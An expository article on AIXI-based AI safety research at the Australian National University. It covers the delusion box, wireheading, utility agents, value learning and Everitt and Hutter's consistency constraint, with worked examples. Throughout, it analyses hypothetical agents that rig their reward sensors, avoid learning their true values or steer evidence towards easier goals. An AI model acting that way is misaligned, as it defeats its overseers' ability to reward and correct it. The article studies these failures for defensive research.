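# AI safety research on AIXI-style agents at the Australian National University

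## AIXI and the doctoral theses written around it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, proposed it in 2000 while working at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Switzerland, and gave the theory its full form in a 2005 book. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, but researchers use it as a fixed description of what a perfectly rational learner would do, which they can prove theorems about and approximate. Hutter named the surrounding theory universal artificial intelligence. A universal agent is AIXI or a related agent that can learn in any environment of a very broad class.

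Hutter later moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where he supervised doctoral students. For years, researchers mainly asked how well AIXI performs. From about 2015, some of the students asked what such an agent would do to the people around it, including whether it would seize control of its own reward signal, rewrite its goals, resist shutdown, or cause irreparable damage while exploring. These questions belong to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and more narrowly to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can.

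### The loop of actions and percepts

In the theory, an agent and its environment interact in time steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, such as moving a robot arm, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. The percept consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the agent's lifetime.

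Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies this loop, usually assuming that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Leike's doctoral thesis at ANU, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), drops this assumption, as Hutter had. The environment may then depend on the entire history, the agent may observe only part of the environment, and some mistakes may be permanent. Permanent mistakes are important for safety because standard algorithms typically learn by visiting every situation many times. That works in a video game, but it is a poor strategy in an environment with traps, which are situations from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost.

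The agent does not know the true environment, so it has to learn about it while acting in it, and exploring takes up steps it could use to collect reward from what it already knows. If it knew the true environment, the best policy would be clear in principle and only hard to compute. Hutter addressed this by replacing the unknown environment with a weighted average of all the environments it might be, and having the agent plan as if that average were the true environment.

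### A prior that favours short programs

Hutter needed candidate environments to average over and a weight for each. He took as candidates every environment that a computer program can simulate. These programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program $q$ is a string of bits that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Each program is one hypothesis about how the world works.

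The prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has seen any data. AIXI gives program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts with 1/1024 and a 20-bit program with about one millionth. The programs form a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and for such a code the weights add up to at most one. (Mathematicians know this as the Kraft inequality. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a later ANU thesis, includes a computer-checked proof of it.)

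Hutter, in *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, traces the scheme to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. The prior follows both by giving some weight to every program that fits the data and more weight to shorter ones. Ray Solomonoff had already used such a prior for pure prediction. His predictions are guaranteed to converge to the right ones if the data come from some computable probability distribution. AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor.

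Many papers use a slightly different form in which the hypotheses are probabilistic environments $\nu$. *AIXIJS*, Aslanides's 2016 master's thesis at ANU, gives the weight of $\nu$ as $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Description length depends on the universal machine, though. A world that takes 50 bits to describe on one machine might take 5,000 on another, and the theory doesn't single out a correct machine. The choice of machine $U$ is therefore effectively a parameter, although Hutter called AIXI parameter-free in the abstract of a November 2025 lecture, the University of Adelaide's *AIML Special Presentation* (2025). Leike proved that unlucky or adversarial choices of prior make the agent misbehave drastically.

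### Updating and planning

As percepts arrive, the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule. Write $h$ for the history and $\nu(h)$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ would have produced the percepts in $h$, given the actions in it. The new weight is

$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\rho} w_\rho\,\rho(h)}$$

An environment that predicted the percepts well gains weight at the expense of those that predicted them badly. The denominator, a sum over all the candidates, is the weighted average, which the literature calls $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi, which by one reading gives AIXI its last two letters).

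Planning comes next. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, the whole definition is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum takes one sequence of actions and percepts, the real past plus one imagined future, and adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly those percepts. Programs whose output doesn't match the past are excluded, so the sum performs Bayesian updating without a separate step. The square bracket holds the reward from now until the end of that imagined future. The alternating sums and maxima work back to the present: the agent averages over the percepts it might see and assumes that it will take the best available action after each one. Because later actions can respond to earlier percepts, an action's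 value automatically includes the benefit of what the agent would learn from it.

The value function is the expected future reward or utility of following a policy from a given history, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under $\xi$. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write it as $V^{\pi}_{\xi,\tilde u}=\mathbb{E}_\xi[\tilde u \mid do(\pi)]$, the expected utility $\tilde u$ when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. For a reinforcement learner, $\tilde u$ is the sum of rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Discounting also removes the need for a fixed lifetime. A designer can replace $\tilde u$ with another utility function without changing the rest of the agent, which makes the framework useful for comparing different kinds of goals.

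### An example with two programs

Suppose an agent has two levers and acts for three steps, with only two programs as possible models of its environment. Program $p$ is 3 bits long, and in its world the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Program $q$ is 5 bits long, and in its world the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 3. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to one.

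With only one step left, the agent would compare 1 for the left lever with $0.8\times 0+0.2\times 3=0.6$ for the right, and pull left. Now suppose it has three steps and tries the right lever first. With probability 0.8 it gets nothing, program $q$ is ruled out, and it pulls left twice for a total of 2. With probability 0.2 it gets 3, program $p$ is ruled out, and it stays with the right lever for a total of 9. The expected total is $0.8\times 2+0.2\times 9=3.4$. Pulling left three times gives 3, as does pulling left once and then trying the right lever. AIXI therefore pulls right first, without needing a separate instruction to explore. (The equation uses the raw weights, 17/32 and 15/32, which give the same ranking.)

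If program $q$ is one bit longer, its share of the weight falls from 1/5 to 1/9, and the expected reward from trying the right lever is only $\tfrac{8}{9}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{9}\times 9\approx 2.78$. The agent therefore pulls left. Both programs predict a reward of 1 from the left lever, so the agent learns nothing and keeps pulling left to the end. If $q$ is true, the agent misses 6 of a possible 9 units of reward because of one extra bit in the length of $q$.

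If $q$'s right lever in the original 5-bit version gave a reward only half the time, one unrewarded pull would not eliminate $q$ but would cut its weight from 0.2 to $0.1/0.9\approx 0.11$. If instead a pull of the right lever in $p$'s world broke the machine permanently, trying it would have an expected reward of only $0.2\times 9=1.8$, and the agent would not pull it. Only the prior protects the agent from this trap, and a prior that gave $q$ more than a third of the weight would lead the agent to pull the lever.

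### Why no computer can run AIXI

The real sum has infinitely many programs in it, and some of them run forever without printing the next percept. Because of Turing's halting problem, no general procedure can identify these programs, so none can compute the weights exactly. Leike's thesis examines how far AIXI is from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. AIXI is not even limit computable, because when actions have equal or nearly equal values, successive estimates can keep swapping their order. Leike showed that a limit computable agent does exist if one accepts any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

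Computable versions of AIXI simplify the problem. Hutter defined AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length $l$ that run within a time $t$, but it is still far too slow to use. Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that samples possible futures and uses a restricted class of models, and it learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man. Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a set of universal agents that run in a web browser. His standard test world is a ten-by-ten grid with one reward dispenser, which pays out with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stands on it. In the simplest setting, the agent has one hypothesis for each square where the dispenser might be, and as it explores without receiving a reward, it shifts weight to the squares it has not yet visited. The agent follows AIXI's method with a very small set of hypotheses and a short planning horizon, so its behaviour illustrates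 the theorems but can't replace a proof about the ideal agent.

### Why safety theorists study an impossible agent

The case for working with AIXI begins with the opening question of *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which is how to design good goals for arbitrarily intelligent agents. A goal may look harmless only because today's agents are too weak to find a shortcut that satisfies it in an unwanted way, and testing weak agents won't expose that flaw. AIXI by definition finds the best policy for its goal, so whatever goes wrong must come from the goal or from the agent's beliefs.

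This helps only if real systems move towards the ideal as they improve. Everitt and Hutter argue in their 2018 report that real systems may do so, because any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like a perfect Bayesian. Their claim is supported by older arguments from the statistician Leonard Savage and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that an agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences does worse by its own standards. Everitt and Hutter also draw a loose parallel with neural networks. A network's range of effectively different settings resembles a class of hypotheses, and its tendency to reach some settings more readily than others resembles a prior. But networks do not update as Bayes' rule requires, and Everitt and Hutter warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical agents. The warning seems right, because a training method may not respond to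 the incentive.

Catt went further and argued that ever better approximations of AIXI will eventually yield practical AGI. The safety argument requires only that capable systems, however people build them, share the features that a given proof relies on, such as planning ahead to maximise a reward signal. The founders of AIXI Labs, a group that works on safety with this theory, give a more practical reason in *Announcing AIXI Labs*. A safety theory built directly on efficient algorithms seems infeasible to them because it would more or less require a replacement for deep learning.

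### The agent outside its world

The loop assumes that the environment affects the agent only through percepts and that the agent affects the environment only through actions, so AIXI's own computation is not part of the world it acts on. Leike calls this the dualistic agent model, after the philosophical view that mind and body are separate.

AIXI's equation can't represent how damage to the agent's hardware would affect its choices. If a hammer were about to hit the computer running the agent, a program in AIXI's sum could represent the hammer as a cause of strange percepts, or of zero reward from then on. But the equation still takes a maximum over actions at every step up to $m$, as though AIXI would go on choosing well whatever happened to its hardware. Everitt and Hutter point out that agent and environment are rarely separate in reality. The environment can damage the agent's internals,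 and an intelligent agent may learn to use the environment to change itself, including its reward function.

To fix this, they include the policy at time $t$ in the model as a variable $\pi_t$. The next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ depends on the current policy, the state of the world and the action. The designer can then have the agent predict either what will happen if it starts with policy $\pi$, including any later changes to $\pi$, or what would happen if $\pi$ stayed in force forever. AIXI makes the second prediction, which is the wrong one in any world where policies can change.

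AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains a second AIXI, because its prior covers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. Leike's thesis solves a version of this problem by constructing a large class of environments, still limit computable, that can include other agents reasoning about the same class. These agents can model one another, though each is still treated as separate from its environment. If they use Thompson sampling (drawing one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, then following the best policy for it), they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

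Researchers are still working on this assumption. The bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, "Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence". *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical research on AI alignment), argues for stating AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within the theory, with the expectation that many can be repaired there. That expectation is reasonable but unproven, and the standard equation still describes an agent outside its world.

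### The theses

Seven theses cover most of this history. Only one, Tom Everitt's *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, is entirely about safety.

| Author | Year | Degree | University | Question | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2008 | PhD | Lugano | How can one define and measure machine intelligence? | Indirect: a formal measure of how capable an agent is |
| Joel Veness | 2011 | PhD | New South Wales | How can one approximate AIXI on a real computer? | Indirect: methods for later experiments |
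| Tor Lattimore | 2013 | PhD | ANU | What can a universal agent learn, and how should it explore? | Indirect: an exploring agent that later safety work examined |
| Jan Leike | 2016 | PhD | ANU | In what sense can a universal agent be optimal? | Indirect: proofs about bad priors and recovery from mistakes |
| John Aslanides | 2016 | Master's | ANU | How do universal agents behave in small simulated worlds? | One experiment on an agent that subverts its own reward signal |
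| Tom Everitt | 2018 | PhD | ANU | How can designers align a highly intelligent agent's goals with their own? | The whole thesis |
| Elliot Catt | 2022 | PhD | ANU | Is universal AI a realistic route to AGI? | One chapter, on dangerous exploration and help from a human |

Hutter supervised Legg, Lattimore, Leike and Everitt. He supervised Aslanides jointly with Leike, and Catt jointly with Veness. Public records of his students are incomplete (the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcus Hutter* page lists only Veness), so the table may well be missing someone whose thesis touched on safety.

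Legg's thesis turned the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments into a numerical score. The score is the sum of an agent's values in all computable environments, each weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$. AIXI gets the top score by construction. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Legg with the theory's philosophical grounding. Leike's results weakened both the score and AIXI's claim to optimality. He calls the score entirely subjective because it depends so heavily on the choice of prior. He also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Pareto optimality, which had been used to support AIXI, therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other policy. Leike was studying optimality, not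 safety, but anyone who wants to predict what a supremely intelligent agent would do has to account for his results, because AIXI's behaviour is undetermined until someone fixes the prior.

AIXI can get stuck on the left lever, as in the example, so it lacks asymptotic optimality, the property that an agent's value converges to that of the best policy in the true environment. Lattimore's agent BayesExp behaves like AIXI most of the time but has bursts of exploration, which are enough to give it a weak form of the property. Several years later, a chapter of Catt's thesis presented a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, because an agent that tries everything sooner or later tries the thing that destroys it. The chapter also describes an agent that lets a human mentor do the exploring. It is based on a paper by Michael Cohen, Catt and others, to which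 Catt mainly contributed the experiment.

Before working on these problems, Everitt wrote a master's thesis on universal induction at Stockholm University, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography. The biography also lists his papers on agents that seize their reward, on self-modification, and on death and suicide in universal agents. He started with the ways agents could fail and adapted the theory to describe them, while his colleagues produced theorems that turned out to matter for safety.

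A speaker biography of Everitt calls his the first doctoral thesis devoted specifically to AGI safety. This is true among the theses in the table, but the claim covers every university in the world, and speakers usually supply their own biographies. It is probably right as worded, though an obscure thesis from 2016 or 2017 could disprove it. Hutter remarked in 2012 that most AI researchers avoided even discussing intelligence, and Leike wrote in 2016 that serious researchers had for decades avoided research aimed at human-level AI and had left the subject mostly to crackpots. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still described AGI safety as an emerging field, and few people can have finished a doctorate in it by then. The wording is also narrow enough that a thesis on machine ethics or the safe control of robots would not count against it.

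## Wireheading and agents that learn values from reward

AIXI's definition doesn't distinguish a reward the agent earned from one it produced by tampering with its own sensor, since both arrive as the same number. Everitt and Hutter illustrated the problem in 2016 with an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors to report 1 whatever the result.

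In its 2016 papers, Hutter's group uses "wireheading" for any case in which an agent subverts the reward or other evidence it receives, and treats an agent's rewriting of itself as a separate problem. Usage shifted slightly in 2017, when Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues counted wireheading as one case in a wider class that includes sensor faults and software bugs, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

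### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what an AIXI-like agent would do if it could edit its own percepts. They split the environment into an inner environment, which represents the real world, and a delusion box between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the inner environment. The part $d_t$ is a program that the box runs on the inner environment's output $o^e_t$, so the agent receives $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts and has to learn this by exploring.

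The box represents anything the agent can reach that carries information to it, such as the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that value different things.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each percept | Yes, to set the reward to 1 forever |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
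| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Not consistently, because it learns little from output that it wrote itself |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the simplicity prior. Let $p$ be the probability such an agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step from working without the box. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $p>1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is 2/3 when $\bar r$ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when $\bar r$ is 0.9. A higher $\bar r$ can delay the switch, but as long as $\bar r$ is below the maximum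 of 1, the agent will use the box when it is confident enough that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent has a much lower threshold for $p$, above which it uses the box. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if the honest route takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 1/128.

Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with "arguments", and reserved the word "proof" for stricter work. The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that the agent has explored enough to make $p$ as high as required. An AIXI with an unlucky prior can settle on a familiar action and stop exploring, as the agent with two levers did, and so might never discover the box. The result is better read as describing what the agent does once it knows about the box. It has nonetheless become a standard premise. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General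 Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) still cites it for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". In the browser demonstrations by Aslanides, an agent stops searching for the reward dispenser as soon as a tile that maximises all its percepts comes within its planning horizon.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations to delude themselves, so they can no longer observe the world. The reinforcement learner overwrites only its reward and still observes everything else, so it can still reason and plan. Ring and Orseau argue that it then behaves much like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A wireheaded reinforcement learner is therefore not necessarily harmless, even though it no longer pursues its task.

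They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. Their argument applies only to a version that already knows the true environment, though they expected the learning version to behave the same way. Even if it does, most people who build an AI want it to do something other than seek knowledge.

### Hibbard's utility agents

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised roughly this objection. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he sought a remedy that would work for many kinds of goal. The agents that use the box all compute their utility from observations. Hibbard proposed that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the modelled world. He gave the example of his dogs, who were out of sight in the kitchen. He judged from his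 mental model that they were resting and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he had a motive to avoid any delusion that would spoil his information about them.

He worked this out in a small world with three on-off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, and $v$ copies the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is on if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was on, but with probability 0.01 the result is flipped. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets a lever to match $r$. It also has a delusion box that replaces what it sees with values of its choice.

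An agent that keeps watching $s$ always knows the next value of $r$. If it turns on the box for one step, it has to reconstruct $s$ from older observations, and it will be wrong one time in a hundred because of the noise. The errors build up if the box stays on longer. Using the box doesn't increase the agent's utility, which depends on the modelled $r$, because faked observations don't change $r$. Hibbard proved that an agent that has learned this world correctly will never choose the box.

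Hibbard pointed out that the proof depends on the noise. In a deterministic world, the agent could learn the rule once and then predict $r$ forever without further observation, so using the box would neither help nor harm it. He also acknowledged that he had shown his remedy to work only in examples and had not proved that it works for any broad class of agents.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared the delusion box to the experiment behind the term "wireheading". In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains. For a reinforcement learner, the delusion box is precisely analogous to the bar. An agent without a reward signal has no exact equivalent, but Hibbard suggested extending the term to any agent that uses the box. By that standard his agents don't wirehead. They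 do need an accurate model of the world, but he thought that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

Everitt and Hutter agreed that such agents, which they call utility agents, avoid wireheading. In their comparison, the reinforcement learner would plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that supplies perfectly pleasant delusions, but the utility agent would not.

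The drawback is that someone has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model the function refers to. Hibbard's designer supplies a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find the parts of its learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps looking. A specification is hard to write for a goal like making humans happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world inside a neural network that its designers can't read. A reward signal avoids both difficulties, since the person giving it only has to express satisfaction with the result. Hibbard (2015) similarly argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically.

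### Value learning and how to cheat at it

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed value learning, which is meant to combine the convenience of a reward signal with the utility agent's focus on the state of the world. The agent assumes that a true utility function exists, assigns a probability to each candidate, and uses its observations to learn which is right. It then acts to bring about states that have high utility under the true function.

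Learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has values and can use them to decide what to learn. Armstrong (2015) analysed this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, using an example he called Cake or Death. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it may ask its programmers which utility function is right.

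Suppose first that the agent has no idea what the answer will be and judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it will bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. By its present 50–50 values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will hold when it gets there. Asking is then worth $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 3=2$, so the agent asks.

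Now suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cake and will produce one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't, it stays at 50–50 and causes three deaths for 1.5. It avoids asking again, although it's now using the right values to judge each outcome. With three cakes on offer against one death, it would have been eager to ask. The fault lies in its beliefs, because an agent that knows what it will conclude should conclude it now. Armstrong turned this into a condition that he called conservation of expected ethics, adapting the name from a post on the forum LessWrong. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

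$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is correct}\mid a)\big]=P(u\text{ is correct}).$$

The agent may learn a great deal about $u$, but no action may shift its opinion in a direction that it can predict beforehand.

Armstrong found that even this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one item or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make, and someone reliable offers to tell it that the moral option is the harder one. Cake and death are symmetrical here, so its expected opinion stays at 50–50 and the condition holds. But its expected utility drops from 1.5 to 1, so it will avoid being told. Armstrong therefore required the equation to hold conditional on any fact, but conceded that he didn't know how to build such an agent and that the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

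### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter based an agent on a version of Armstrong's condition. In their approach, called value reinforcement learning, the agent still receives an ordinary reward signal but treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function $u^*$.

The model has one step, in which the agent takes an action $a$ that leads to a state $s$. A principal, such as a chess referee, looks at the state and gives an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. This signal passes through a delusion function $d_s$, which is part of the state, and the agent receives the observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$. If the sensor is accurate, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged its sensor to read 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the referee decides.

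The agent has two belief distributions. $B$ concerns what will happen: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there. $C$ concerns what is valuable, and starts from a prior $C(u)$ over candidate utility functions. It also implies a prediction about reward,

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u),$$

which is the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$.

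These two predictions differ when the sensor is rigged. For example, an agent new to chess may know that the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1 but have no idea which positions are wins. In a given position, a reward of 1 might have probability 1/3 under $C$, but it is certain under $B$ if the agent knows that it has fixed the sensor at 1.

After observing $r$, the agent discards every utility function that gives $s$ a different value and rescales the rest to get the posterior $C(u\mid s,r)$. It never sees $\check r$, so it has to take the observed reward at face value. The value of an action is

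$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

$V(a)$ evaluates each state by what the agent will believe after seeing the reward, as Armstrong recommended. On its own, this does nothing to prevent wireheading. Every utility function consistent with an observed reward $r$ assigns the state the value $r$, so the sum over $u$ is $r$, and $V(a)$ reduces to the expected observed reward. The unconstrained agent is therefore equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner. If it can, it will choose a state with a rigged sensor and then conclude from the high reward that the state was good.

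### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. They call an action consistency preserving if, in every state $s$ it might lead to, $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward $r$. The constrained agent picks the consistency-preserving action with the highest $V(a)$.

The proof takes two lines. For any such action, $C(r\mid s)$ can stand in for $B(r\mid s)$, and Bayes' rule then gives

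$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The agent's average opinion after the reward equals its opinion before it, which is Armstrong's condition applied separately in each state. Substituting this into the value function removes the reward altogether:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent now maximises expected utility under $C$, as a utility agent would if it averaged over several candidate utility functions, and it can't raise that utility by changing what its sensor reports. It can still learn from what it observes, which Everitt and Hutter compare to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

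With this constraint, the designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent might tamper with its sensors, or work out from the agent's internal representation whether it has done so. The agent only has to compare two of its own probabilities.

### The chess example

In Everitt and Hutter's worked example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also choose any setting for its sensor. Two possible utility functions both give the neutral position a value of 0, but the true one, $u_1$, gives losing −1, while $u_2$ gives it 1. The agent has a sensible prior, with $C(u_1)=2/3$ and $C(u_2)=1/3$.

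| Action | Observed reward | Unconstrained value | Consistency preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The unconstrained agent deliberately loses with its sensor fixed at 1. Only $u_2$ is compatible with a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the posterior for $u_2$ rises from 1/3 to 1, and losing is the best possible outcome under $u_2$. The agent has steered the evidence towards the utility function that is easier to satisfy. The constraint excludes this action because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 in that state, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. Without it, the neutral position has an expected utility of 0 and losing has $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent stays neutral.

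The published example contains some errors, though they don't affect the theorem or the agent's choice. Everitt and Hutter give the neutral position an unconstrained value of 0 under any delusion. But neither utility function allows a reward of 1 there, so if the sensor shows 1, Bayes' rule divides by zero and the posterior is undefined. They also describe two delusions as consistency preserving, one that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. Both preserve consistency in the neutral position, but neither does in the lost position, where $C$ gives a reward of 0 zero probability and swapping the signs would reverse the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

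The sign-swapping sensor does show a limit of the constraint, however. If the agent gave $u_1$ and $u_2$ equal probability, swapping the signs would not change the predicted rewards, so losing with a swapped sensor would satisfy the constraint. Both positions would also be worth 0 to the agent, so it would have no reason to avoid this action. After losing, it would observe a reward of 1 when the referee had given −1, and would become certain that losing is good. The constraint keeps the agent from expecting to gain from a delusion, but it still allows some delusions that lead the agent to believe the opposite of the truth.

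Armstrong made the same complaint about his own principle in a short June 2016 post, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*. Suppose an AI learns its values by asking people questions. It could build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or one that works out what they are about to answer and rewires them to say the opposite. Both plans conserve expected ethics, since neither biases the result in a direction the AI can predict.

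### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the constrained agent in a small program. Its world has 20 states, made by combining five inner states with four delusion functions: an accurate sensor, one that reverses the sign of the reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. Rewards are the whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there are ten candidate utility functions. The agent acts by choosing which state to be in.

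The constrained agent must first obtain a $C$ that agrees with its $B$. In a state with an accurate sensor, the probability of each reward must equal the combined prior of the utility functions that predict it. Each such state gives up to seven linear equations for the ten unknown prior probabilities. One state gives too few equations, but with two well-chosen states the agent recovered $C$ by least squares to high precision.

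The ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent took only consistency-preserving actions, which under most parameter settings led only to states with accurate sensors. Even actions leading to a sign-reversing sensor usually failed to preserve consistency, because the prior was asymmetric.

The experiment provides modest evidence. Everitt and Hutter constructed $B$ from a prior over utility functions and an exact description of what each delusion does, so a matching $C$ was guaranteed to exist, and they told the agent which two states to trust. The experiment confirms that the algebra works when its premises hold, but it doesn't show how often they would hold.

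### The premises

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the agent acts only once. The reward arrives after that action, so nothing the agent learns from it can affect what it does. In the theorem's final formula, the agent chooses using only its prior $C(u)$. An agent that did this at every step with a fixed prior would never benefit from its rewards. If it instead updated the prior but judged each step by the current version, its later goals would differ from its present ones, and it would have a motive to stop itself from learning. Everitt and Hutter's value function uses the future posterior to avoid this problem, and Armstrong's arithmetic gives reason to hope that this works. Everitt and Hutter left the sequential case as an open problem.

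The proof also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree exactly wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter considered two ways to arrange this. A designer can derive $C$ from $B$, as in the experiment, given a finite list of utility functions and a few states or actions for which the sensor is certain to be accurate. Running the agent under controlled conditions might supply those states or actions. Alternatively, the designer can derive $B$ from $C$, which requires knowing how every state distorts the reward. A designer who knew that could have the agent maximise the inner reward directly, without the constraint.

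Exact agreement seems especially hard for a universal agent to meet. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every program that fits the history, so almost any action might lead to almost any state. A mismatch in just one of those states rules out the action, so the agent could easily have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter assumed this does not happen. They asked whether the condition could instead hold on average across states, and whether approximate agreement would be enough, but answered neither question.

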